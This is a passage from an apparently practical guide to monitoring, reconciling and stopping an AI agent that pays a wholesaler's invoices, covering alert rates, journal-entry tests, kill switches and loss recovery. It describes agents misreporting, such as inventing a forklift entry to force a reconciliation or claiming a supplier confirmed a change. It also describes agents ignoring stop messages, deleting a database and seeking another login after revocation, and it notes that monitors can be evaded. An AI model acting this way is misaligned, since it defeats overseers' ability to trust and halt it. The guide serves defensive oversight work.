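The method also treats whatever happened during the learning period as normal. If the agent overpaid a supplier from its first day, overpayment becomes part of the pattern. A baseline that updates itself can come to treat slow changes as normal too. If the average overcharge within the price tolerance rises gradually from €1 to €4 per invoice over a year, the daily loss rises by €600 without a sudden jump. The company should therefore also compare each month with a fixed reference period.

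This kind of monitor would probably have missed the outdated identity policy in Guda and colleagues' deployment entirely, because the agents were doing what they had done the week before, even though the policy had changed.

### A second model that reads the trace

A language model can look for problems that depend on meaning, such as a price difference that the agent mentioned early on but left out of the ledger entry, or an email to a supplier that accepted new terms. Ferrando describes language models as good at recognising patterns but error-prone and without formal guarantees. He therefore wants conventional monitors to keep control and to discard a model's suggestions when they prove unreliable. At the wholesaler, a second model could add alerts, but it shouldn't be able to dismiss an alert from an exact rule, such as one that flags payments without a matching bank record.

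The reviewing model needs the original task, the tool calls and the records from other programs. If it receives only the agent's summary, it will judge how convincing the summary is. It should answer narrow questions and cite the record behind each concern, so that a person can check the concern quickly. It should preferably be a different model from the one the agent uses. A hidden instruction in a supplier document could still mislead both, because both read the same documents. Agents and outsiders can sometimes evade any of these monitors, which is another reason to use more than one kind.

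Having the second model read each finished trace once is affordable. At €2 per million tokens, reading a 50,000-token trace costs €0.10, or €20 a day for 200 invoices, compared with €260 to run the agent. If the second model reread the whole history after every tool call, it would use as many tokens as the agent and double the bill.

Published error rates give only a rough idea of what to expect:

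- **Rules applied to recorded traces.** Suppose five of the wholesaler's 200 daily invoices were bad. At the rates Kekatos and colleagues measured on AgentDojo (70 percent detection, 29 percent false alarms), the rules would flag about 61 invoices, only three or four of them bad. A log that includes approvals should produce fewer false alarms.
- **A model that checks commands.** Anthropic's automatic check missed 17 percent of real cases, but with only 52 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. This check also worked before the action and on code, so it may do better or worse on finished accounting traces.
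- **A model that reviews permission requests.** In OpenAI's illustrative sample, the reviewer refused seven of 10,000 agent actions, a rate that would produce three or four alerts a day at the wholesaler. But a small number of refusals doesn't show how many bad actions the reviewer let through.

### The alert sum

Suppose five of the invoice agent's 5,000 daily tool calls are bad. A monitor that catches 80 percent of them finds four. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 4,995 calls, it raises about 50 false alerts. Staff then have about 54 alerts to review each day, which takes about nine hours at ten minutes per alert.

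At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the same monitor raises about nine alerts, including the same four real ones, and the review takes an hour and a half. Improving detection from 80 to 100 percent would find only one more bad action a day. For a monitor like this one, reducing false alarms is usually the more urgent improvement:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Review time |
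|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 54 | 4 | 9 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 55 | 5 | 9 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | 0.1% | 9 | 4 | 1 hour 30 minutes |

One person working eight hours can review 48 alerts. If 54 arrive each day, the queue grows by six a day and reaches 126 after 21 working days. The reviewer will probably rush to keep up and become less careful. Security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

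As the agent improves, each alert is less likely to be real. If the agent makes one bad call a day instead of five, the monitor with a 1 percent false alarm rate still raises about 50 false alerts a day, but it finds a real problem on only four days in five. The reviewer then dismisses more than 60 false alerts for every real one.

A company comparing products also has to check whether each rate is per tool call or per invoice. A 1 percent false alarm rate per tool call is much worse than 1 percent per invoice. If false alarms are independent, the chance that a harmless invoice with 25 calls triggers at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 percent. A monitor that judged whole invoices and flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones would raise only about two false alerts a day.

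### Decide what to review first

The company can check everything with a monitor that needs little compute, then use a more careful monitor on whatever the first one flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to cut the compute overhead of its constitutional classifiers, which detect policy violations in a model's output, from 23 percent to about 1 percent. For the wholesaler, it would mainly save staff time. Suppose a second model reads the 54 alerts and dismisses 90 percent of the false ones, but also 10 percent of the real ones. About nine alerts remain, and the share of bad actions that reach a person falls from 80 to 72 percent.

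That may be a good trade for misspelled supplier names but a bad one for payments to new accounts. Alerts about money leaving the company should go straight to a person, largest amount first. The second model can screen alerts about odd wording or extra tool calls, and staff can read a few dismissed alerts each week to see what it misses.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. In two hours, the invoice agent pays about 50 invoices, worth €75,000 in total. Even an accurate monitor will do little to reduce that financial exposure if nobody reads its alerts until the next morning.

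## Compare the agent's books with outside records

An AI agent's payments are easier to check than most of its actions because other parties record them too. When the invoice agent pays €1,500 for packaging, the bank records the transfer, the supplier records the payment and the warehouse records the delivery. The agent writes none of these records, so a wrong entry in its ledger will usually disagree with at least one of them. Staff can find the disagreement without predicting the mistake or reading the trace. Most of the agent's other actions leave a record only in its owner's systems. If it writes a misleading email, for example, nobody outside the company keeps a correct version to compare it with.

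### From the purchase order to the cash forecast

A three-way match compares the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice. The payment program already does this before each payment, but repeating it at the end of the month catches later changes. Suppose the warehouse returns 20 of 100 boxes a week after the agent paid for all of them. The second match shows that the wholesaler paid for 100 boxes and kept 80, so at €15 a box, the supplier owes it €300. The match still misses inflated prices and false receipts, and it works poorly for services, which usually have no goods receipt.

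The next step is bank reconciliation, and it matters whether the company compares totals or individual lines. Suppose the wholesaler also lets its agent close the books at the end of the month. The ledger shows €1,941,200 in the bank, but the bank statement shows €1,940,000. The ledger lacks two items, a €1,080 direct debit from the energy company and €120 in bank charges. Instead of looking for them, the agent records a €1,200 payment for a forklift repair that never happened. Both totals are now €1,940,000, and a comparison of totals passes. A line-by-line comparison fails in three places:

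| Ledger entry | Bank line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging supplier, €1,500 | Packaging supplier, €1,500 | Match |
| None | Energy company, €1,080 | Bank line without an entry |
| None | Bank charges, €120 | Bank line without an entry |
| Forklift repair, €1,200 | None | Entry without a bank line |

If nobody looks at the lines, the agent may pay the energy bill again when the invoice arrives, because the ledger shows no earlier payment.

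The matching program should compare the account number, payment reference and date as well as the amount. If it compared only amounts, and the energy company had taken exactly €1,200, it would have paired the company's direct debit with the forklift repair. Some differences are due only to timing. For example, a transfer sent at 17:55 may appear on the next day's statement. The program can carry such an entry forward, but it should alert a person if the entry still has no bank line after two working days, because otherwise the agent could explain any false entry as a payment still in transit.

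The statement also has to come straight from the bank. If the agent downloads a PDF and passes on the figures, both records the company compares have gone through the agent. Gould, in *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problems?*, recommends getting structured data directly from the bank instead of having a language model interpret PDF statements. He works for the vendor Circit and has a commercial interest in better data connections, but the advice is sound for a company of any size.

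Even a perfect bank reconciliation misses a payment that is wrong in both records. If a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details, the ledger and the bank both show €1,500 going to the same account. The supplier's own statement, which lists the invoices it considers unpaid, still includes the €1,500. Supplier statements also reveal invoices that the agent never entered and credits that it never claimed. They don't reveal overcharging, because the supplier's books contain the same inflated price, and whoever invents a supplier can also fake its statements. Someone other than the agent should receive the statements. If the agent also handles sales, the company can ask customers to confirm what they owe, which may expose sales that never took place.

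Stock counts test the warehouse's records. If the system shows 1,000 boxes and a count finds 900, the company may have paid €1,500 for boxes that never arrived. Theft, damage or a counting mistake would produce the same gap, so the count shows only that somebody needs to investigate. The person who records deliveries shouldn't do the counting. Counts also don't check value. In the CoffeeBench simulation, a kilogram of coffee was on the books at $12,000, and a count would have confirmed that the coffee existed without revealing that its value was wrong.

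Finally, the company can compare its cash forecast with what it actually spent. The wholesaler expects to pay suppliers about €6.3 million in a month with 21 working days. If it pays €6.6 million, the extra €300,000 needs an explanation even if every invoice matches its order, because buyers may have agreed to higher prices or the agent may be paying early. The comparison won't reveal losses smaller than the forecast's usual error, so if that is up to 3 percent, or €189,000, it will miss two false €1,500 payments a day, which add up to €63,000. The company should prepare the forecast from open orders and past bank statements, without using the agent.

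### Tests for suspicious entries

Auditors also search the ledger with journal-entry tests. A journal entry records one transaction, and a test is a rule that picks out entries with features common in fraud or error. *Audit Focus*, from staff at the PCAOB, the US regulator of audits of listed companies, mentions entries in seldom-used accounts, entries by people who don't normally make them, round amounts, and late entries with little or no explanation. It also warns about accounts with unreconciled differences. The accounting firm Meaden & Moore adds amounts just below someone's approval threshold. The Journal of Accountancy points out that employees can also split a large entry into many small ones to avoid approval.

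Some of these signs mean little when an agent keeps the books. One login makes nearly all the entries, it may work at any hour, and it can write a fluent explanation for every entry, including the false ones. The wholesaler could adapt the tests like this:

| Test | Usual form | Change for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Same supplier, date and amount | Compare invoice numbers without spaces, dashes or leading zeros, because the agent may read the same scan differently the second time |
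| Payments just under a limit | Amounts between €4,500 and €5,000 | Add up each supplier's payments over a week, and check whether the pattern changed when someone told the agent about the limit |
| Changed bank details | Payments soon after a change | Compare the account number with earlier bank statements, and find the message that led to the change |
| Period-end entries | Late entries with little explanation | Also look for entries made soon after a reconciliation failed, on any day |
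| Firms that both buy and sell | The same name on both lists | Compare tax numbers and bank accounts, and look for sales that brought in no cash |
| Prices far from the market | Large changes from the last price | Compare with the median price from other suppliers, leaving out firms that also buy from the company |

The last row is based on CoffeeBench, in which Sugiura and colleagues revalued stock at the median price over 14 days. They classed a circular trade as inflated if a price exceeded 1.5 times what consumers would pay. A wholesaler could start with the same multiple, although this threshold would miss a supplier that overcharged by 40 percent.

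Digit tests are another standard method. According to Benford's law, the share of amounts that begin with the digit d is about log₁₀(1 + 1/d) in many kinds of data, so about 30 percent begin with 1 and 10 percent with 4. If someone keeps splitting invoices to stay under €5,000, too many amounts may begin with 4. But a wholesaler that buys the same €1,500 of packaging every week will have too many that begin with 1. Legitimate business practices can cause deviations, as Journal of Accountancy's *Using Benford’s Law to reveal journal entry irregularities* (2022) points out.

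None of these tests can find an entry that is missing from the list. The company should therefore export the list directly from the ledger software and check that the opening balance plus all the entries equals the closing balance. It can't assume that its annual audit will do this work. The PCAOB staff say that auditors of smaller listed companies often fail to check whether the list is complete, and some don't test any of the entries that meet their own fraud criteria. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US securities regulator (the SEC), also mentions insufficient journal-entry testing.

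### How well the tests perform

The main problem with simple rules is the number of false alarms. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, generated a year of entries for an imaginary company that trades in garden tools. They applied four rules, which selected the 1,000 largest amounts, cash payments above €1,500, entries made at least ten days late, and entries made at night or on weekends. Among 51,076 entries, the rules flagged all 573 that the team had altered, along with 10,019 normal ones. The false alarms are more informative than the perfect detection rate, because the team had chosen which entries to alter from those the rules selected. The invoice agent handles about 50,000 invoices a year, so similar results would mean about 42 alerts per working day, with only two or three of them real.

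Adding machine learning reduced the false alarms. The team fed the rules' results into an isolation forest, a program that looks for entries it can easily separate from the rest. This combination still found all 573 altered entries but flagged only 1,881 normal ones, which would reduce the wholesaler's alerts to about ten a day. Keeping only the entries that both methods flagged reduced false alarms further, to about 1,200, but missed 19 altered entries. The data were artificial and fairly simple, so results on a real ledger could be quite different.

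A detector with a high hit rate can also miss whole types of anomaly. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in four real ledgers and compared nine detectors that rank entries from most to least suspicious. In the largest ledger, with about 280,000 entries, three detectors placed an average of 98 anomalies in their top 100. But at least about 96 of these were the same type, an entry in an account that nobody had used before, so an auditor who read all 100 would have seen almost no examples of the other four types.

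The team therefore also used a score that counts each type only up to its fair share of the list, here 20 of the 100 places. The three detectors scored at most 0.226 out of 1 on this measure. A detector that compared each entry with its nearest neighbours found only a third as many anomalies but scored at least 0.284, because the ones it found were more varied. The wholesaler can apply the same idea without machine learning. If a bookkeeper has time to check 12 suspicious entries a day, they can take the two most serious from each of the six tests instead of the 12 with the highest overall scores.

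The anomaly closest to a forced balance was especially hard to find. The team also used a public artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, which Gronewald had helped create. In 20 of these entries, a payment settled a transaction of an unrelated kind, as if the invoice agent had used a packaging payment to settle a cleaning bill. The detector that found the most anomalies in its first 1,000 entries didn't reach one of these 20 until entry 4,641. A model trained on labelled examples also found none in its first 1,000. The detectors examined each line separately, whereas reconciliation directly checks the link between two lines. When the error lies in that link, each line may look ordinary on its own.

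Feedback from a reviewer didn't remove the blind spots. When one detector learned from an auditor's decisions on the public ledger, it mostly got better at finding types of anomaly the auditor had already seen. The average number of anomalies it found per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, but the number of types rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

In the same study's four real ledgers, between 3.9 and 19.8 percent of entries matched an earlier entry on all ten recorded fields, including the account, the tax code and a standardised amount. At those rates, a duplicate check based on such fields would flag between 8 and 40 of the wholesaler's 200 daily invoices. Adding the invoice number to the check should remove most of these false alarms.

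### How often to compare

Bank reconciliation should run every evening, since the statement is available daily and a program can match 200 lines in seconds. A daily check would find the missing energy payment before the agent had much chance to pay the bill again. A monthly check also has to match 4,200 payments at once, so an agent can more easily find an unrelated entry to fill a gap. Supplier statements usually arrive monthly. For stock, the warehouse can count a few shelves each week instead of closing for a day once a year.

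Another reason to catch classification errors early is that the agent may copy them. Suppose the wholesaler rents pallets for €600 a week, and the agent records the first invoice as an equipment purchase. The next week, it looks up how it handled the last pallet invoice and does the same. After a year, the books show €31,200 of rent as equipment the company owns, and overstate its profit. Bank reconciliation doesn't reveal this, because every payment is correct. The errors in AccountingBench also started small. According to Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountants' after the first month.

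The UK audit regulator's guidance for audit firms, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (FRC, 2026), describes a similar problem. In its example, an auditor gives an AI tool a memo from the previous year that is partly out of date, so the tool's output leaves out important considerations.

Correcting the ledger may not be enough, because the original entry remains after a reversal and the agent could still copy it. The lookup tool should return only entries that a person has confirmed. Better still, the company can give the agent a fixed list that shows which account to use for each supplier and type of purchase. A bookkeeper then needs to check the first invoice of each new type on the day it arrives, before the agent can use it as a precedent.

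### Who should do the reconciliation

The agent that keeps the books shouldn't reconcile them, because it can make them match the outside records by changing its own entries. This may happen without any attempt at concealment if the agent's task is to remove the difference. When the documents are sound, telling a model about the difference can help. In 45 cases where Gemini 3 Flash had written the right entries but reported the wrong balance sheet, Tumpati and colleagues found that one round of feedback corrected 84 percent. But a company doesn't know in advance whether the documents are sound, and the same feedback can do harm when they contradict one another. A person should therefore see each difference before the agent is told about it, and nobody should simply tell the agent to remove it.

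An ordinary program is better than a second language model for matching the records. Gould calls most accounting "calculator work" and points out that 99.9 percent accuracy on 10,000 records still leaves ten wrong. At that rate, a model would mishandle about four of the wholesaler's 4,200 payments a month. Gould's description of such errors as essentially random may be too optimistic, since a model can misread the same supplier's invoices in the same way every time. General accounting scores are also weak evidence of how well a model reconciles accounts. Only 12 of the 101 questions in DualEntry's benchmark cover bank reconciliation, so one question changes the result for that category by about eight percentage points.

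Current professional guidance doesn't rule out using AI for this work. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* notes that COSO treats automated transaction processing and reconciliation as a capability of generative AI, with its own risks and controls. The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects external auditors to refer to COSO's guidance more often when they assess such controls. A company that lets a model reconcile its accounts should therefore be ready to show an auditor how it validates the model's output.

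The FRC supports using AI in audits but warns that small errors can grow as they pass from one part of a system to another. It also gives the example of a tool that evaluates a company's controls one by one and overlooks a weakness that several of them share. An AI reconciler could make the same mistake by accepting 30 differences of €40 as too small to matter, without noticing that they all involve one supplier.

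A language model is more useful for investigating the differences that the program finds. If 1 percent of payments have no matching bank line, the model has two a day to investigate. It can search the invoices and emails for a likely cause and show the bookkeeper the relevant documents. It will miss some problems, since the six models that Tumpati and colleagues tested noticed a contradiction in only 1,110 of 1,380 attempts. The bookkeeper should open the documents before accepting the model's explanation, and only the bookkeeper should be able to post the correction or mark the difference as resolved.

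## Stop the agent, undo the damage and settle the loss

Suppose the packaging supplier phones the wholesaler to ask why four €1,500 invoices are overdue. The ledger and the bank statement both show all four as paid, but the money went to a fraudster. Weeks earlier, the wholesaler had received a forged letter with a new account number for the supplier. The invoice agent passed it to a bookkeeper with a note that the supplier had confirmed the change, although nobody had asked the supplier. The bookkeeper updated the record, and the person who approved payments to the new account relied on the same note.

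Nobody knows yet whether other suppliers' details are false too. The agent normally pays out about €37,500 an hour, and its limits allow up to €200,000. Staff therefore need to stop the payments before they understand the cause.

### Four degrees of stopping

A company can slow an agent down, make it read-only, revoke its credentials or halt it completely. It should decide in advance who may order each measure and which events trigger it automatically. For the invoice agent, the plan might look like this:

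| Measure | Who may order it | Automatic trigger | Half-finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down, from 40 payments an hour to five | Any bookkeeper | The agent reaches its hourly payment limit | Continues, but most payments wait |
| Read-only: the agent can read records, but other systems refuse its payments, emails and changes | Any bookkeeper | The bank statement shows a payment that matches no invoice | Requests wait for a person |
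| Revoke credentials | Finance manager or IT staff on duty | The agent uses a login that isn't its own | Staff check open requests with the bank |
| Halt: stop the harness, background programs and scheduled jobs | Finance manager or IT staff on duty | The agent keeps trying to act after losing access | Staff check open requests and take over the queue |

Limiting the agent to five payments an hour, each capped at €5,000, reduces the largest possible loss to €25,000 an hour. This limit suits a vague suspicion, such as an unexplained rise in tool calls. After the supplier's phone call, read-only mode is better because any further payment could go to the wrong account.

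A bookkeeper shouldn't have to prove that something is wrong before making the agent read-only. If the suspicion is mistaken, an hour's pause delays about 25 invoices. Only a more senior person should be able to restart the agent, since a mistaken restart can lose money.

### Why a message to the agent isn't enough

Telling the agent to stop works only if the message reaches the model and the model follows it. The harness passes on a new message only when it next calls the model, so a payment already under way will still go through. In a long run, the harness may drop the message when it shortens the history. The model may also ignore the message, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

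Blocking the agent's login in the payment program works whatever the model does, but staff have to revoke every credential the agent could use, including copies in files, and close any open sessions. They also have to cancel any transfers the agent has scheduled.

An agent whose login stops working may look for another one, as the PocketOS agent did. Staff who revoke credentials because they distrust the agent should therefore also halt the harness.

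### How an abrupt halt can do harm

If IT staff shut down the payment program just after it sends a transfer, it may not record the bank's reply and could pay the supplier twice when it restarts. The program should give each payment a unique reference so it can check with the bank whether the transfer went through before trying again.

A long halt also creates a backlog. After two working days, 400 invoices worth about €600,000 are waiting. The daily limit of €400,000 is only €100,000 above normal daily payments, so the agent needs six working days to catch up. Some suppliers may stop deliveries before then. The company needs a way to pay urgent invoices by hand, and at least two employees who still know how.

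### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms have more experience stopping fast automated systems. On 1 August 2012, software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

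Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, the firm installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

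From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The server with the old code then kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

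Senior staff could see unusual positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The figures also lagged because of the heavy trading. Technicians searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

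Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. The technicians' failed repair is also a good reason to stop a system before trying to fix it.

### Limits and kill switches in trading

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and orders that appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify these controls every year. The rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

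The EU has more detailed requirements for stopping. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to:

- set limits on the price, value and number of orders before they use an algorithm
- be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately
- have the system switch itself off after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on
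- generate alerts within five seconds of an event
- be able to shut down without disrupting the market, and test these arrangements every year.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms can combine switches and procedures rather than connect a single button to every system, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any chosen group of them. Exchanges need a kill switch too. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), they can use it when a firm is technically unable to cancel its own orders, or when the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

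Rules alone don't ensure that such controls keep working. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits or had no adequate procedure for returning a limit to normal after a temporary increase. It recommends checking regularly that blocks take effect.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The wholesaler can copy most of this. The finance manager should be able to make the payment program, mail server and database all refuse the agent's requests with one decision. The bank can be the outside party with its own switch, in case the wholesaler's systems stop responding. The wholesaler should agree with the bank in advance on whom to call and which employees may ask for payments to be blocked, and then test the procedure once.

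However, a trading kill switch cancels unfilled orders, while an invoice payment may already be final by the time someone notices it. Knight could also sell the shares it had bought by mistake, and its $460 million loss was about 7 percent of the roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. A company that pays a fraudster can lose the whole payment.

Language-model agents are also harder to contain. Knight's software had one way to trade and didn't look for another, but an agent with several tools might try a second if the first is blocked. Software can check trading limits exactly because they apply to prices and quantities, but it can't check with the same certainty whether an email to a supplier accepts new contract terms. The trading rules are therefore good evidence for hard limits and rehearsed shutdowns, but they don't show that a kill switch will stop every action an agent takes.

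### Recover from the diverted payments

By the time the wholesaler makes its agent read-only, four payments totalling €6,000 have reached the fraudster's account, and a fifth is due to leave that afternoon. One employee should call the bank immediately while others start on the records.

1. **Preserve the trace.** Staff copy the log, the agent's instructions, its permission settings and the forged letter to a separate account. They do this before anyone updates the software, because an update could overwrite evidence.
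2. **List every affected record.** The false confirmation may not be the only one. Staff search the traces for every change of bank details that the agent passed on. If there are nine, someone phones all nine suppliers, using numbers that the company had before the change.
3. **Reverse the payments where possible.** The wholesaler cancels the fifth transfer and asks its bank to recall the other four.
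4. **Restore the data.** Staff put the supplier's old account number back from the earlier version of that record. Restoring the whole database from a backup would also erase weeks of valid entries.
5. **Correct the books.** The bookkeeper can't simply reverse the four payment entries, because the €6,000 did leave the bank. Instead, they move the €6,000 from the supplier's account in the ledger to an account for money that the company is trying to recover. The four invoices then show as unpaid again.
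6. **Tell those affected.** The supplier needs to know when it will get its money, and that someone is forging its letters. The company should also notify the police, its insurer and its auditor, and check whether it has to report a leak of personal data.
7. **Restart with narrower permissions.** The agent no longer handles messages about bank details. The mail system sends them to an employee, who must phone the supplier before anyone changes the record.

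How much money can be recovered depends largely on the type of payment. If the wholesaler had paid by card, the card issuer might have recovered the money from the merchant through a chargeback. With an ordinary transfer, the bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but a fraudster may already have withdrawn it. Noto and Marshall (2026) warn in *Averting Risk Of AI Fraud Errors As Instant Payments Rise* that payments on the two main US instant networks settle irreversibly within milliseconds. The company should therefore avoid instant transfers to new or changed accounts, since a slower payment leaves some time to cancel.

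Suppose the recipient's bank still holds €1,500 and returns it. The wholesaler has then lost €4,500 and still owes the packaging supplier €7,500 for the five invoices.

The agent shouldn't return to full speed immediately. It can spend a day in read-only mode while staff compare its proposed payments with their own decisions, then make five payments an hour for another day. Staff should also look for the same weakness elsewhere. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that system without asking more broadly whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The wholesaler's staff should check which other decisions rely on a confirmation that only the agent has recorded.

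### Who bears the loss in the United States

If the wholesaler were an American company, its bank would probably not have to refund the €4,500, because an order that passed the agreed security procedure can bind a company even if nobody authorised it. This rule comes from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. Under Arizona's version, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, the procedure must be a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure in good faith.

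The wholesaler could still have a claim if the bank skipped an agreed check. For example, the bank might have to bear the loss if the agreement required a second employee to confirm every transfer to a new account and the bank accepted one without this confirmation. But if the wholesaler's own payment program sent the order with a valid login and the bank made every agreed check, the wholesaler has little basis for a claim, because the forged letter deceived the wholesaler and not the bank.

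Consumers have more legal protection. US law typically limits their liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. However, Mondaq's later briefing explains that a transfer from a consumer's account generally counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent their login, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Credit card customers can dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss.

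### The banks' new terms

In late 2026, large American banks changed their contracts to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that under JPMorgan Chase's new terms, effective in January 2027, a customer who gives an AI agent access authorises everything it does. Citi holds customers responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, and Citizens and PNC have made similar changes, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi's change doesn't apply to the bank's own AI tools.

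Wells Fargo's terms matter most for the stopping procedure. The bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces that from 24 November, it may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came from the customer. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that customers must withdraw the agent's authority in time, keep proof and show it to the bank on request, and that they remain liable until they have told the bank about the withdrawal. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) also covers the bank's online service for businesses, so companies may face the same conditions.

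Revoking an agent's access inside the company may therefore not be enough. If the wholesaler's bank had such terms, staff would need to notify the bank at the same time and save the confirmation. In the Realtid article, the consultant Elaine Duffus raises a case that the terms leave unclear, where a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carried on anyway. Blocking the agent's login at the bank would make this much less likely.

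### Liability in the EU and UK

The wholesaler pays in euros, so European rules may matter more to it. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank that sends a payment to the account number its customer supplied has generally carried out the order correctly, even if the number belongs to the wrong person. The bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Banks and business customers can agree to drop several consumer protections, so the wholesaler has to check its contract.

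The UK has similar rules. Its compulsory refunds for victims of transfer fraud cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so they don't cover a wholesaler that pays its suppliers €300,000 a day.

It is less clear how to divide the loss when an agent buys something by mistake. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that in September 2026 six banks, including ING and NatWest, called the current allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" while proposing principles for agent purchases. Banks have a stake in how other companies share these losses.

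### Claims against the provider and the insurer

The wholesaler could try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent. According to Mondaq, American law has no specific rule for disputes between users and providers of payment agents, so courts would apply general principles to each case. The outcome would depend on what the user asked for, how the agent understood it and what records exist. The trace could help the wholesaler by showing that the agent invented the supplier's confirmation. It could also help the provider by showing that an employee changed the bank details without calling anyone.

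The contract may cap the provider's liability, for example at one year's fees. If the wholesaler pays €260 a day for 250 working days, it could then recover at most €65,000. That would cover the diverted payments but not the losses from a serious fault, since the agent can pay out €400,000 in a day. Contract terms may not protect providers from every lawsuit. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports a senior New York enforcement attorney's warning that consumers might bring product liability claims if an agent mishandles their money. The warning was a comment at an industry event, not a court ruling, and it concerned consumers rather than companies.

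Insurance may cover part of the loss, but the company needs to agree the policy's wording with its insurer before an incident. A policy written for theft by outsiders may not cover a payment that the company's own software sent with a valid login. The wholesaler should ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers forged supplier letters, mistakes by an AI agent without any fraud, and the cost of restoring data. It should also ask about exclusions for AI, conditions such as phoning suppliers before changing their details, and the deadline for reporting a loss. With a deductible of €10,000, the wholesaler would receive nothing for the €4,500, but the policy could still cover part of a larger loss if a fault ran for a whole day.

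## Test the monitoring and compare it with current practice

After a month with few alerts, the wholesaler can't tell whether its invoice agent made few mistakes or its controls missed them. Published results can't settle the question, because the evidence is weak. Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims about making agents safe and gave seven the lowest rating, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. The wholesaler therefore has to test its own controls. It can plant known errors, check a random sample of unflagged invoices, and rehearse stopping the agent.

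### What to measure

Four numbers describe most of what the company needs to know:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share caught | Errors that a control blocked or flagged, divided by all the errors in the test | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Time to detection | Time from the wrong action until a person or program recognises it as wrong | A payment leaves at 10:00 and the reconciliation flags it at 18:00, so eight hours |
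| Loss before detection | Money that the fault cost the company in that time | Five wrong payments of €1,500, or €7,500 |
| Share of actions covered | Actions that at least one control examined, divided by all actions that took effect | 4,000 of 5,000, or 80% |

A monitor's coverage, the share of the agent's actions it sees, limits the share of errors it can catch. If a monitor catches 90 percent of the errors it sees but sees only 80 percent of the agent's actions, it catches about 72 percent of all errors, provided errors are equally common in the actions it doesn't see. The company can't calculate coverage from the monitor's own log, so guardscope compares that log with a separate record from the operating system.

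Average detection times can mislead. Suppose the company finds five errors after two minutes, ten minutes, three hours, one day and nine days. The median is three hours and the average is two days, but the error that lasted nine days probably cost the most. Errors that nobody found have no detection time, and leaving them out makes a poor monitor look fast. The company should count them as slower than every error it found, and report the longest delay along with the median.

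COSO also lists precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real. COSO suggests setting an acceptable range for each of several measures instead of a single pass mark, so a monitor can't pass just by flagging everything.

### Plant known errors

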